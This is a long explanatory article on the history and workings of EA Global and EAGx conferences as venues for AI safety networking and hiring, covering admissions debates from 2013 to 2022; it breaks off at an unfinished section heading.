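# EA Global and EAGx conferences as places of AI safety networking and recruitment

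## What the conferences are and how a weekend there works

EA Global is the main conference series of the effective altruism movement, and EAGx events are its regional counterparts. Both usually last two or three days and draw between a few hundred and well over a thousand people. The programme consists of talks and workshops, but attendees spend much of the weekend in short one-on-one meetings arranged beforehand. People who work on AI safety, or would like to, use these meetings to look for jobs, staff, grants and collaborators.

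Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the most effective ways to help others. Some members donate part of their income, and others choose their careers based on how much good they can do. They group the world's problems into cause areas, such as global health, farm animal welfare, pandemic prevention and AI safety. The conferences cover all of these areas, though members disagree about which deserves the most effort.

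AI safety means technical and policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. People in the field might test whether a model deceives its users or draft rules for the companies that build these models. Their employers include AI companies, charities, university groups and government institutes. Many of the jobs are only a few years old, and few degree courses lead straight to them.

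The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity, has an events team that runs EA Global and supports the other conferences with money, advice and software. Most figures about the conferences come from CEA staff, who have an interest in the events looking successful, so it matters what each figure counts.

### Four kinds of event

CEA runs or supports four formats, which differ mainly in whom they are for and who decides who may come.

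| Event | Organiser | Intended audience | Who decides admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global | CEA's events team | People from any country who know the movement's core ideas well and already act on them | CEA staff |
| EAGx | A local team, with CEA's money and support | People who know the core ideas and want to learn what to do with them, mostly from the region | The local team |
| EA Summit | Local organisers, usually with a small grant from CEA | Newcomers, with experienced people as mentors | Local organisers, often without a formal application |
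| EA Connect | CEA, online | Anyone curious about effective altruism | Nobody: registration is open to all |

As with TEDx, the "x" means that a local team uses the name and chooses its own speakers and attendees. A member of CEA's staff gave rough costs for 2024 and 2025 in a comment under *Upcoming EA conferences in 2025* (2025). An EAGx cost $70,000 to $280,000, and CEA aimed for a paid team of four to six people who together spend up to 1,500 hours on it. A Summit cost $10,000 to $30,000 and took 150 to 400 hours of work.

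EA Summits are the newest of the four. CEA tried them in Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa in 2024. They are unrelated to the Effective Altruism Summits that began in 2013 and preceded EA Global. According to CEA's *Announcing a new CEA supported local event series*, EA Global and EAGx mainly help people who already know the movement get more involved faster, and win over newcomers only as a side effect, whereas a Summit has to introduce the ideas. CEA therefore puts less weight on meetings between attendees at Summits, because it thinks two newcomers are less likely to make a useful connection and may pass misconceptions to each other.

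Anyone could register for free for the December 2025 edition of EA Connect, the Centre for Effective Altruism's online conference, but earlier admissions decisions still determined whom attendees could formally ask to meet. People whom an EA Global or EAGx team had recently accepted could book meetings with one another, while everyone else could book only with volunteer mentors. The Centre's calendar in late October 2026 listed no EA Connect for that December.

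### One attendee, from application to follow-up

A software engineer who has finished an online course in AI safety and wants to work in the field can apply to EA Global through an account on the movement's website, using a short form about her work and plans. CEA staff read the form and aim to answer within two weeks. According to CEA's *EA Global 2026*, one approval covers every EA Global in the same year.

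According to *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, an FAQ for applicants from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), staff look mainly for signs that a person acts on altruistic goals, for instance in choosing a job or a thesis topic. They sometimes admit people with little history in the movement whose professional background would help other attendees. CEA says that asking for travel support does not lower an applicant's chance of admission. Applicants can also let CEA pass their details to organisations that are hiring, so an employer may hear of them before the event. Staff of relevant organisations often get in more easily, because CEA invites some of them directly.

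The default ticket costs $500, and students and job seekers can request a free one. Some EA Globals are free with a suggested donation, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) set at £400 for London 2025. CEA says its events cost $500 to $2,000 per person to run, with EA Global towards the upper end, so a full-price ticket often covers only part of that cost.

A week or two before the conference, attendees get access to Swapcard, the conference app. Their profiles state what they do, what they want to talk about and what they can offer. Each attendee then has to choose whom to meet from more than a thousand other profiles. For the San Francisco conference in July 2022, the organisers also gave attendees a spreadsheet with information on everyone present (EA Global, 2022), and attendees at recent events still filter such a list by cause area or expertise. Local groups coach their members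 on how to prepare. EA Switzerland's *Office Hours* (2026), an online session before that year's London conference, covered profiles, schedules and meeting etiquette.

To ask for a one-to-one meeting, an attendee picks a person, a free time and a meeting point in the app and adds a short message. If the other person accepts, the meeting goes into both calendars. Experienced attendees disagree about how much care the message needs. In *Advice for getting the most out of one on ones*, an older discussion among attendees, several contributors wanted the message to name a specific topic and explain why the sender chose that person. *5-Minute Advice for EA Global* treats pasting the same line to 20 people as good enough, and rates the resulting meetings ten times as important as talks. Specific messages respect the time of senior people, who get the most requests, but pasted ones probably fill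 a calendar faster.

In the meeting, a job seeker mostly asks questions. One contributor to the older discussion had drafted a list that includes what holds the field back, which skills a role requires, how an employer chooses people to interview, and what to add to a CV to be a good candidate in a year. The answer to the last question could help the engineer more than a friendly chat with someone famous.

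If someone has no free slot, an attendee may still find them at office hours, when a speaker or expert takes questions from anyone who turns up, or suggest a call the following week. Topic meetups bring together people with a shared interest, such as AI safety, for a series of quick introductions, and attendees can then book longer meetings with anyone who seemed promising. Many events also hold a career fair, where organisations staff tables and visitors need no appointment. EAGxBerkeley in August 2026 scheduled two hours for one on Friday evening. The conference app also has a jobs board.

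The London 2025 conference opened with a reception on Friday and ran all day Saturday and Sunday, finishing at about six on Sunday evening. More than 400 people came to the closing session, in which the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse discussed effective altruism's relationship to AI safety. CEA records many of the talks and publishes them online, so an attendee who skips one for a meeting can usually watch it later. EA Global's organisers wrote in their 2022 guide that one-to-one meetings were often the better use of time, and that first-time attendees commonly wished they had spent longer arranging them in advance.

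After the conference, an attendee sends thank-you notes, reads what people recommended and applies for whatever came up. Some attendees set aside a morning for this at *Reflect & Connect*, a session in London after EA Global where people working in AI safety could work out what to do next. The organisers' page showed 55 people going and a waiting list.

### What employers and grantmakers do there

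Employers use the same tools to find candidates. A research manager with a vacancy can mention it in her profile, post it on the jobs board, take a table at the fair and search the attendee list for people with the right background. Candidates will also write to her. A good meeting normally ends with an invitation to apply through the usual process, since the meetings are not job interviews. CEA's organisers have long urged staff of EA organisations to use the weekend to mentor newer people too, so a half-hour meeting may give a newer person career advice while the employer gets a first look at a candidate. The current code of conduct forbids attendees from misrepresenting their credentials or professional ties, or using scheduled meetings for romantic purposes.

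Grantmakers, who decide which projects get money from a foundation or fund, have less need to advertise. They hear short accounts of projects, ask what the money would pay for and who else is working on the problem, and tell people whether it is worth submitting a formal application later. They can also ask researchers in the same building what they think of an idea. A job seeker may also want to meet a grantmaker if she would rather get funding for a few months of independent research than join an organisation.

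Established groups come for similar reasons. MIT FutureTech (2026), a university group that studies the economics and risks of AI, thanked eight people for representing it at EA Global London in May 2026. The people they met included staff from the research organisation Epoch, the UK government's institute for testing AI systems, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants. The group reported a lot of excitement about its research. It named no grant, hire or joint project, but these would have been early to expect because it published its note on the last day of the conference.

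Recruiters may also be looking for founders. Karolina Sarek chairs a grantmaking fund for animal welfare and co-founded a programme that helps people start charities. In a testimonial on CEA's website, she says she consistently met promising candidates for the programme at EA Global. CEA chose the quotation to promote the event, and it concerns charity founders in general rather than AI safety. Still, a jobs board could not easily replace this use of the conference, because co-founder roles at charities that do not yet exist are not advertised.

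### How many meetings take place

The best-known figure for the number of meetings at a conference comes from EA Global London 2025, which 1,596 people attended. In *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), CEA's programme lead for EA Global wrote that more than 10,000 meetings had likely happened over the weekend. He did not explain how he reached this estimate or say whether he was counting meetings booked or meetings held.

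If each of 10,000 meetings involved two people, the average was about 12.5 meetings per person (20,000 divided by 1,596). The true average could be higher, because he wrote "10,000+" and the app also allows small group meetings. It could be lower if he was counting bookings and some people didn't show up. *EAGxOxford 2026* (2026) tells applicants that people at EAGx events have a dozen such meetings on average. That is close to the estimate here, but it describes a different kind of event and also gives no source for the number.

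The number of meetings per person also varies around the average of 12.5. Someone who follows the advice to book 20 will be well above it, while someone who came mainly for the talks may have had three. Assuming half an hour each, 12.5 meetings would take a little over six hours, a good part of one of the two full days.

Each attendee in London had 1,595 others to choose from and, on this estimate, met fewer than 1% of them in a planned conversation. Profiles, attendee lists and introductions therefore matter, because a newcomer who books meetings with the wrong dozen people gets little from the rest of the crowd. The choice is not getting easier. In May 2026 Solar, one of CEA's organisers, wrote in *David Solar's quick takes* that London 2026 had already drawn more applications than the year before and looked set to be the largest EA Global yet.

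### Why short meetings matter in a small field

An AI safety organisation may have to choose among a physicist with one blog post on the subject, a programmer who has finished an eight-week course and a graduate whose thesis only touches on it. Their records are short and hard to compare, whereas a hospital hiring a surgeon can check a licence, years of supervised practice and references from people whose standards it knows. Half an hour of conversation can show what a CV does not, such as whether a candidate can explain why a problem matters, take criticism and say what they would try next. This evidence is limited and favours people who talk well, but it can be enough to decide who should get a work test or a second conversation.

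Newcomers to the field have difficulty because they do not know what work exists. Many organisations are small, some projects have no public page yet, and a role can appear because a grant came through the month before. Job titles are not much help to someone who has never met a person who holds one. A newcomer can read about research on AI systems for weeks without learning that a particular team needs an engineer more than another theorist, which a member of that team could tell her in five minutes.

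Both arguments depend on who else attends. In its announcement of the Summits, CEA credited the high return it sees on EA Global and EAGx largely to the application process, which it believes raises the quality of the one-to-one meetings. But it also acknowledged there that some committed people it would like to see do not come, possibly because the application makes the events look exclusive.

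## 2013–2021: from the first summits to a selective networking event

### The summits of 2013 and 2014

Organisers used an application process for the 2014 Effective Altruism Summit, before EA Global existed. The summit was the second of two gatherings in California that grew into the conference series.

The first summit ran for a week in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013. About 60 people gathered in a house, according to HuffPost's *Elon Musk, Superintelligence, and Maximizing Social Good*, a first-hand and very enthusiastic account of the 2015 conference. Leverage Research, a group that worked on growing the movement, ran the summit, according to *Four focus areas of effective altruism*. A participant's diary, The Life You Can Save's *Effective Altruism Summit*, describes a first day of icebreakers and introductions from eight organisations. These included two groups that encourage giving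 to fight global poverty, an animal advocacy group, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on theoretical problems in making advanced AI safe.

The next evening Peter Thiel, a billionaire technology investor, argued that the world needed new inventions more than it needed to spread existing ones. The diarist for The Life You Can Save noted that he had funded some of the groups present. In an answer to *Did Peter Thiel give "the keynote address at an EA conference"?* (DPiepgrass, 2022), Evan Gaensbauer named Leverage Research and MIRI as the two groups Thiel supported. He wrote that Thiel was drawn to the movement mainly by AI, and stopped giving to MIRI once he came to disagree with its pessimism. The diary records the talk and the funding, but Gaensbauer's account of Thiel's motives deserves some caution because he wrote it nine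 years later.

The 2014 summit began with a retreat from 27 July to 1 August, which kept the intimate format of the year before, followed by a weekend conference in Berkeley. An organiser announced it on the rationality forum LessWrong in *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* (2014), writing that reducing existential risk was part of the movement "more than ever". An existential risk is a threat that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. When a reader asked how much effort to put into the application, the organiser replied that limited space forced them to be "pretty selective".

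A month before the event, the organisers expected 175 people, charged $600 and still had places. They particularly wanted people who were new to the movement and did not yet work in it full time, according to *Effective Altruism Summit is One Month Away*. By 2019, CEA gave being new to the movement as one of its reasons for rejecting applicants.

MIRI gave four talks at the 2014 retreat and summit, joined a panel and held office hours (MIRI, 2014). An AI safety employer was therefore already meeting interested people individually, though this is weak evidence that it hired any of them.

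### Three conferences within a month

In 2015 CEA replaced the summits with a more formal series called EA Global. It held three conferences within a month, in Mountain View, Oxford and Melbourne. Mountain View drew over 400 people, and the organisers expected about 300 in Oxford and 100 in Melbourne. In a comment under the Centre for Effective Altruism's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025), someone who went to Melbourne without knowing anybody remembered catering of carrot sticks, corn chips and hummus, and said they later worked with many of the people in the conference photo.

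A few hours before the Oxford event began, MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) asked what kind of conference would bring MIRI staff together with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households in East Africa. This mix was a large part of the appeal, but it also led to the argument over the Mountain View conference.

That conference ran from 31 July to 2 August on Google's Quad campus. More than 800 people applied, about twice as many as attended. The organisers looked for traits such as critical thinking and chose equal numbers of long-standing members of the movement, people with looser ties to it and newcomers. About a fifth of attendees came from outside the United States.

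Recruitment was one of the stated purposes. Tyler Alterman, EA Global's president that year, told HuffPost that meeting in person made it much easier to share ideas, change one's mind, recruit people and find funders. Joey Savoie came partly to find staff for Charity Science, a fundraising charity he had co-founded. The number of newcomers surprised him, and he suggested separate introductory and advanced events, much like the later division between EAGx and EA Global. Many attendees skipped talks to keep talking to each other or plan joint projects.

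The talks covered global poverty, animal advocacy, policy and how to choose between causes. Jacquelline Fuller, director of Google's philanthropic arm, gave a keynote on measuring charitable work. Her team had used Google Earth to find thatched roofs, a sign of poverty, for a project with GiveDirectly. It had also helped another charity develop remote sensors that showed which wells still worked.

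### What speakers argued about AI

The main event of the weekend was a panel on AI on 1 August. The panellists were Elon Musk, who had given $10 million for AI safety research that January; Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; and Nate Soares of MIRI. Musk called AI the biggest existential risk he could see, by a fairly wide margin. He complained that researchers were racing to build superintelligence, by which he meant a system more capable than humans in general, without asking what would happen if they succeeded. Russell closed by saying he wanted his colleagues to take it for granted that AI should benefit humanity, just as doctors take it for granted that medicine is for healing patients.

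The moderator had asked for questions on the movement's online forum beforehand. Several of those in *Effective Altruism Global SF panel on AI question* were about careers. One person asked which jobs would suit someone unlikely to succeed as a researcher in mathematics or decision theory, and how to start towards them. Another asked whether the field needed money or researchers more, given Musk's donation and MIRI's plans to hire. Someone replied that a candidate could apply to MIRI and state how much she would donate from another job if rejected, so that MIRI could choose between the person and the money. These exchanges show that people already wanted to work on AI safety in 2015 and looked to the conference for guidance.

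Bostrom also gave a keynote on why existential risk should come first. Earthbound Report's *Where is effective altruism going?* (2015), by a blogger who caught up with the sessions afterwards, summarizes Bostrom's reasoning. The Earth could stay habitable for about a billion years, and if our descendants settled other parts of space, there could be as many as 10^58 happy lives in the future. Even a tiny improvement in the chance of reaching that future would therefore be worth billions of lives. Extinction would permanently prevent that future, so preventing extinction matters more than speeding up progress. Bostrom concluded that altruists who accept the argument "should focus exclusively on minimizing existential risk".

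Jeff Kaufman argued for the other side in a talk published as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). He said Britain's health service would pay up to about $50,000 for a treatment that gave someone a year of healthy life, whereas the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated, very roughly, that deworming programmes in poor countries did the same for $75. Kaufman accepted that few people worked on AI risk and that an extra contribution could therefore achieve a lot, but he objected to the lack of feedback. Researchers might decide that a safe AI needs certain properties, prove theorems about them and win the respect of mathematicians. If they had picked the wrong theorems, he said, they would have no way to find out, and everything would still seem to be going well.

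### Dylan Matthews's objection

Dylan Matthews, a journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, wrote about the weekend for Vox under a headline about coming away worried. NextBillion reprinted the opening as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews thought the movement, which had begun with global poverty, was turning increasingly to computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees told him that poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison.

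He traced that phrase to a calculation. Boing Boing (2015) quoted the simpler version: about 108 billion people have lived, but if humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be around 3 quadrillion. Everyone who had lived by 2015 would make up 0.0036% of that total. The larger version comes from Bostrom and uses expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Bostrom estimated that 10^52 lives of 100 years each could lie ahead if humans spread between solar systems and learnt to run human minds on computers. Even if this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, Bostrom argued, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^20 lives.

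The inputs that Matthews quoted in fact multiply out to 10^30 lives (10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20), which is ten billion times more. This doesn't change anyone's conclusion, which rather supports Matthews, because an argument that reaches the same conclusion despite a discrepancy of that size depends little on its numbers.

Matthews had two main complaints about the calculation. First, he thought people made up the probabilities. A $1,000 donation to MIRI might cut the chance of extinction by 10^-17 and save 10^35 lives in expectation, or it might cut the chance by 10^-66 and save far less than one. He did not believe anyone understood AI well enough to tell these cases apart. Second, he thought the reasoning could justify almost anything, a problem he illustrated with a puzzle philosophers call Pascal's Mugging. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) quotes the passage, in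 which a wizard asks for $10 to cast a spell that will save humanity from extinction. With enough future lives at stake, even a tiny chance that the wizard is honest makes paying the $10 worthwhile.

He also wrote that computer science graduates at the conference had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was to do computer science research, and that the movement's lack of diversity helped such beliefs spread. He suspected that more AI research might bring the disaster closer. He warned, too, that a movement that puts too much into its own growth could become very good at expanding without helping many people. Kaufman had made much the same point on stage, recommending that people divide their efforts equally between growing the movement and helping people directly.

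### How well the objection stands up

Replies appeared within days. In *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, Ryan Carey pointed out that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had come up with Pascal's Mugging and had presented it as an unsolved puzzle rather than as a reason to donate. Carey argued that the case for AI safety did not need tiny probabilities. He said Matthews had only given reasons to be unsure, such as doubts about whether human-level AI was possible or whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people, and that someone unsure about such things should guess closer to 50% than to one in a quadrillion. He borrowed a comparison from Rob Wiblin, another speaker at the conference. A volunteer in a US presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the result, yet nobody rejects volunteering on the principle that the odds are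 too long.

This reply is effective against the claim that AI safety is nothing more than Pascal's Mugging, but less so against the worry about invented numbers. Doubt about whether AI is dangerous may justify putting the danger near 50%, but Matthews was asking how much another $1,000 for MIRI would reduce that danger. Carey did not estimate this and left it to critics to show that the effect was small.

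In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander criticized the use of 10^-66 as the chance that a donation helps. He imagined a researcher about to switch on a dangerous AI who is swept up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists, all on the day a presidential election ends in a tie and just after he has won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander multiplied rough odds for each event and got 10^-65. Anyone who uses 10^-66 is therefore saying that a donation is less likely to help than this story is to happen, a claim Alexander thought no sane person would believe on reflection.

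Alexander was surely right that the probability was not as low as 10^-66, but with 10^52 lives at stake, anything well above 10^-52 makes the donation look worthwhile. Ruling out 10^-66 therefore persuades only people who already accept stakes of that size and are willing to multiply them by very small probabilities. Alexander agreed that Pascal's Mugging was philosophically shaky and said the field did not depend on it, but this part of his reply relies on the same multiplication. His appeal to consistency was better, because Matthews cared a great deal about animals, and a critic could just as easily complain that helping chickens distracts from helping poor families and makes the movement look odd.

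Carey seems to have had the better of the argument over whether AI safety research is self-defeating. He listed work that need not speed up AI, such as briefing politicians, forecasting and favouring safety techniques over raw capability. He was less convincing on bias. He complained that critics call outsiders uninformed and computer scientists self-serving, so that nobody is allowed to worry about AI. He also named people who had come to the subject against their inclinations, such as Yudkowsky, who had originally wanted to build AI. But Matthews was describing the crowd, which was drawn largely from the technology industry and could overrate computer science even if its leading thinkers had come to AI safety reluctantly.

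Kaufman's objection does not depend on an estimate of the odds. A donor could accept that AI is dangerous and that too few people work on it, and still doubt that anyone can tell useful research from useless research. This doubt is not decisive either, since it may only mean that the field should look for better ways to check its progress, but it is harder to dismiss than Matthews's argument about tiny probabilities.

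Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at CEA were more conciliatory. In *Effective altruism is a big tent*, they called it indefensible to dismiss the suffering of people in poverty. They described those focused on AI as a minority and noted that Fuller, who directed $100 million a year towards education, development and renewable energy, had spoken just before the AI panel. They also accepted that the movement could be self-congratulatory and needed to become more diverse.

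Earthbound Report took a middle position. Its author criticised the priority given to AI, mainly because nobody could measure whether donations reduced the risk, but he thought it premature to say that AI had derailed the movement. He noted that Melbourne had a whole session on parasitic worms, which got less attention because Elon Musk was not part of it. He was more troubled that he could find no speakers from the countries the movement was trying to help.

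### One large conference, then smaller ones

In 2016 CEA tried a single large conference. Over 1,000 people spent two and a half days on the Berkeley campus that August, according to Future of Life Institute's *FLI August, 2016 Newsletter* (2016). Most applicants who were reasonably involved in the movement got in. Amy Labenz, who began working on EA Global that year and now directs CEA's events, remembers that the team was tiny, had a very small budget, and brought in everyone at CEA to help in the final stretch.

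Some attendees found the event too big and felt lost. CEA went back to holding several conferences a year, partly to save people travel costs. In 2017 it gave each one a theme: Boston was about expanding the movement's frontiers, London was academic, and San Francisco was a community event with looser admission. CEA hoped applicants would choose by theme, but they mostly applied to the nearest one.

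Oliver Habryka, who had helped organise earlier conferences, thought CEA had lost something by splitting them up. In his view, the 2016 event made everyone aware that the movement was shifting towards long-term causes and away from relying almost exclusively on randomised trials and GiveWell's style of charity evaluation. Even people who skipped the opening talks knew the main points by Sunday, because others discussed them. He felt that without one event that everyone attended, European and American members had drifted apart and tension over causes had built up. Habryka was talking about long-term causes in general, not just AI safety. But if he is right, a large conference can affect what thousands of people consider normal to work on, beyond its effect on individual jobs and grants.

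The attendance figures for these years do not all count the same thing.

| Event | People | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2013 | 60 | Participants, as HuffPost reported two years later |
| Summit, 2014 | 175 | The organisers' expectation a month before |
| Mountain View, 2015 | Over 400 | Attendees |
| Oxford, 2015 | About 300 | Expected participants |
| Melbourne, 2015 | About 100 | Expected participants |
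| Berkeley, 2016 | About 1,000 | CEA's round figure |
| San Francisco, 2019 | 499 | Attendees |
| San Francisco, 2020 | 620 | Planned capacity, before the pandemic |

### Why CEA turned away committed people

By late 2019, EA Global had become hard to get into. That December, West, Mayhew and Wise of CEA's admissions staff explained why in *More info on EA Global admissions*. They wrote that the typical person they rejected had once been barely involved in the movement, but applicants had become much more involved over the previous two years, and the typical person rejected was now knowledgeable and had several years of involvement. They also suspected that many committed members no longer applied because they expected to be rejected. CEA approved about two-thirds of applications in 2019.

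CEA could reject an applicant for reasons that had little to do with merit. It might have accepted only some members of a local group, or preferred a first-timer to someone who had attended several times. It might also have expected that nobody at the conference could help much in the applicant's field. Undergraduates and people fairly new to the movement were at a disadvantage, though CEA still wanted some of them to attend and find mentors.

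CEA was also more likely to refuse people in fields that already had many members of the movement, and gave the example of someone starting to move into cultured meat or machine learning. Machine learning underlies most modern AI, so anyone who wanted to do technical safety research would probably have to learn it. By 2019, it seems, enough people were trying that a beginner no longer stood out. An experienced policy professional with little history in the movement could be more welcome, since she could mentor others in a field where advice was scarce.

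West and colleagues had considered and rejected other ways to allocate places, including a lottery. High prices would favour people with money, and a first-come, first-served system could reward whoever clicked fastest. They believed applications came closest to giving places to those who would use them best, but admitted to mistakes. CEA had once refused someone who joined Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders, less than two years later.

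As a compromise, a commenter proposed that CEA admit the obvious cases, refuse the clearly unsuitable ones and draw lots among the rest, as some people have suggested for research grants. CEA's team replied that it already chose fairly arbitrarily among similar applicants, such as students from the same university group, but had never tried true randomisation. Another commenter thought that even snap judgements would be better than chance. Neither side had data, though CEA's reply suggests that a lottery for the middle group would have done little harm and might have made refusals easier to accept.

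Refusals hurt partly because people took them as a judgment on whether they belonged. Habryka said attendance had become a sign of who counted as a member, and that he thought differently about people who had tried and failed to get in. One person who had attended four years in a row said they felt unvalued when they were put on the waiting list without explanation. CEA's team doubted that attendance meant so much, because many deeply involved people never came, but it promised to put more information in its emails.

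### How large a networking event should be

CEA said it kept its conferences at 500 to 650 people, including speakers, staff and volunteers, because of the complaints about 2016 and the cost of venues. Larger venues were much more expensive or less suitable, and CEA subsidised every ticket. Lunch seating also limited the size of the San Francisco conference planned for March 2020. Even after booking the restaurant next door, CEA could seat only 550 people, until it revised its agreements and found room for another 70.

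Habryka wanted at least 1,000 attendees. He thought the value of a conference grows roughly with the square of its size, because the number of possible pairs of attendees grows that way. Going from 500 people to 1,000 raises the number of pairs from about 125,000 to about 500,000. CEA's team instead expected each additional person to add less value than the one before. Another commenter had skipped that year's London conference because large events made it harder to find the people she wanted to talk to.

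The number of pairs probably overstates the benefit, since doubling attendance doesn't double the number of meetings each person can hold in a weekend. Attendees do get a wider choice of people to meet, which helps a lot if they are looking for one of the few people in a narrow field and can find them. CEA came to a similar view, and hoped that better matchmaking, through formal programmes or an app, would let the conferences grow without anyone feeling lost. It had tried several matchmaking programmes in 2019.

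CEA had also stopped planning the event around the talks. For London 2019, it admitted more people than could fit into the opening session, because attendees had been skipping talks since Mountain View and CEA assumed that some would be elsewhere.

### Online in 2020, in person again in 2021

The pandemic then moved EA Global online. Robert Harling, who later became its programme lead, had mostly stuck with friends at his first conference, in London in 2019. He recalls in *10 Years of EA Global* rearranging his bedroom to look more professional on camera and pushing himself to book eleven one-to-one meetings.

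Harling's account is one person's memory, but the online format would have pushed most people the same way. People can't meet strangers in a lunch queue online, so they usually have to arrange conversations, and watching a talk live on a screen offers little more than watching a recording. Moving online also removed the limits that CEA had described a few months earlier, since nobody needed a seat at lunch or a flight to San Francisco. But it could not easily replace the chance encounters and shared mood that attendees had valued since 2015.

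When people met in person again in London in 2021, booking meetings was already a well-established habit. CEA approved more than 90% of applications for that conference. Frances Lorenz, who had flown in from Canada for her first one, had constantly been encouraged to book one-to-ones, so she messaged many people and was surprised by how willing they were to help. Sawyer Bernath, who then ran the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), contacted her first, offering advice because he had seen that she was trying to build a community of people interested in AI safety.

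At the 2014 summit, people with questions about AI safety had to find MIRI's office hours. By 2021, the head of an organisation could look for newcomers and approach them himself. Lorenz does not mention getting a job in AI safety as a result. She joined the EA Global team as a contractor in January 2023.

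## 2022: rapid expansion and the dispute over rejected applicants

### More conferences, and money to travel to them

CEA planned three EA Globals for 2022, along with EAGx events in Oxford, Boston, Prague and elsewhere, according to Vaintrob and Wiley's *EA conferences in 2022* (2021). The EA Globals took place in London in April, San Francisco in July and Washington, D.C. in September. About 1,500 people came to San Francisco, according to Scott Alexander's *Open EA Global* (2022), the essay that set off the year's main argument about admissions. That was more than twice the size CEA had thought sensible in 2019. CEA expected the year's EAGx events to reach nearly 5,000 different people.

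Few attendees seem to have minded the larger crowd. When CEA surveyed them after San Francisco, 53% wanted the number to stay the same, 34% wanted more people and 14% wanted fewer. Eli Nathan, who led EA Global at CEA, gave these figures in a reply to Alexander and pointed out that only people who had been admitted could answer. He thought a large crowd was less of a problem than in 2016 because attendees could now use the conference app to find the right people.

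CEA worked hard to attract applicants. In May, Nathan and Labenz wrote in *Apply to attend an EA conference!* (2022) that applying took ten minutes, promised "generous financial and travel support" and urged even the undecided to apply. Anyone CEA accepted could get a travel grant by requesting a reasonable amount. Local groups could get funding for their members to travel together, according to *EA Groups Feb 2022 Newsletter* (2022). CEA also began to support community events other than EAGx conferences.

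Ticket sales could not pay for this expansion. CEA later explained why it had less to spend, citing Open Philanthropy and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of effective altruism's biggest donors.

Wide advertising combined with a high admissions bar disappointed some applicants. One newcomer applied to EAGxBerlin and was advised to try a conference nearer home. He then applied to EA Global in Washington, and CEA advised him to try an EAGx. He wrote in a comment on *Open EA Global* that he wished the website had not invited him to apply "with such cheer".

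### Alexander's case for an open conference

Alexander, who had defended AI safety against Dylan Matthews in 2015, wanted CEA to admit anyone who wanted to come. He noted that the American Psychiatric Association's last conference had drawn 10,000 people and that NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, had drawn 13,000. CEA could therefore run a much larger event, and was keeping EA Global small by choice. Alexander gave six reasons why he thought this was a mistake.

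He began with the hurt that rejection caused. A friend of his had volunteered at EA Global for several years until the organisers said the friend was not impressive enough to attend. When something later went wrong and the organisers begged for help, the friend visibly delighted in refusing. Nathan replied that EA Global exists to make the world better rather than to make members of the movement happy, but that CEA had made a mistake if rejections made the world worse overall.

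Alexander accepted this standard and tried to apply it. In his example, CEA rejects 1,000 people a year. If 5% of them give up on the movement in anger or discouragement, and another 5% who would have stayed after a good weekend at the conference drift away, the movement loses 100 people. He called these numbers "totally made up". Nathan answered that CEA had looked into the question and believed the discouragement was real but fairly small. He was more concerned about people who never applied. Alexander had no data and Nathan gave none, so neither estimate is much use to an outsider. Half of Alexander's 100 would drift away without being discouraged by the rejection, so a study of discouragement alone would miss them.

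Alexander also doubted that anyone could reliably pick out promising people. In his early twenties he had earned $20,000 a year teaching English in Japan, while the journalist Kelsey Piper had taken leave from college and was babysitting for room and board. By 2020 ambitious students were asking them both for career advice. Piper was a poor example, because commenters who had known her at Stanford said she had led the effective altruism group there and had obviously been promising, and she agreed that people could judge her by her blog. But these commenters had known her personally and CEA had only an application form, so their account doesn't show that CEA would have recognized her promise.

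Alexander's third reason was that conscientious people would not apply. He often skipped EA Global himself to avoid taking a place from a student who would get more out of it, and when he mentioned this in a group of five, two others said the same. Nathan replied that nobody was taking anyone's place, because CEA admitted everyone above a fixed bar. Readers then found an acceptance email asking people who couldn't come to say so, "so that we can give your spot to another applicant". CEA's FAQ also listed limited space as the most common reason for rejection. Nathan corrected both the email and the FAQ. Alexander's mistake about admissions was a natural conclusion from what CEA was telling people.

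Alexander also cited Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people select by it. He argued that if CEA chose people who fitted its current picture of promise, it would miss those with new ideas. At a reception in 2017, he had sat across from a recovering alcoholic who campaigned against social pressure to drink. Alexander was not convinced that this was a better cause than bed nets, but he thought about that conversation more than any other from the weekend. The anecdote supports his argument but also partly undercuts it, because the campaigner had got into a conference with an admissions process. One commenter added that the best independent thinkers would be the least affected by the movement's norms. That may be true, but someone who ignores those norms could also write an application that reviewers dislike.

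Alexander then objected to treating the event as purely for networking. He thought that learning about the movement, hearing the latest ideas and seeing friends were all good reasons to come. Nathan answered that attendees consistently rated one-to-one meetings as the most valuable part, that newcomers were often better off learning the basics first, and that EAGx served a broader audience. He conceded that the name "EA Global" might mislead people. One speaker broadly accepted the focus on networking but missed the big talks. He was giving much the same talk at one EAGx after another because no single event brought everyone together to hear it.

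Finally, Alexander argued that CEA could have both kinds of event. It could open the conference and restrict only the app, so that the 1,500 most promising people could still arrange meetings among themselves. Or it could open EA Global and run selective conferences on particular subjects, such as AI, or limit travel grants to 1,500 people even if 10,000 came. Nathan liked the idea of specialist conferences, including one on AI safety, but said CEA had no capacity to run them and encouraged others to apply for its support to do so. He thought restricting the app would make people feel even more like second-class members.

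### Would a bigger crowd spoil the conversations?

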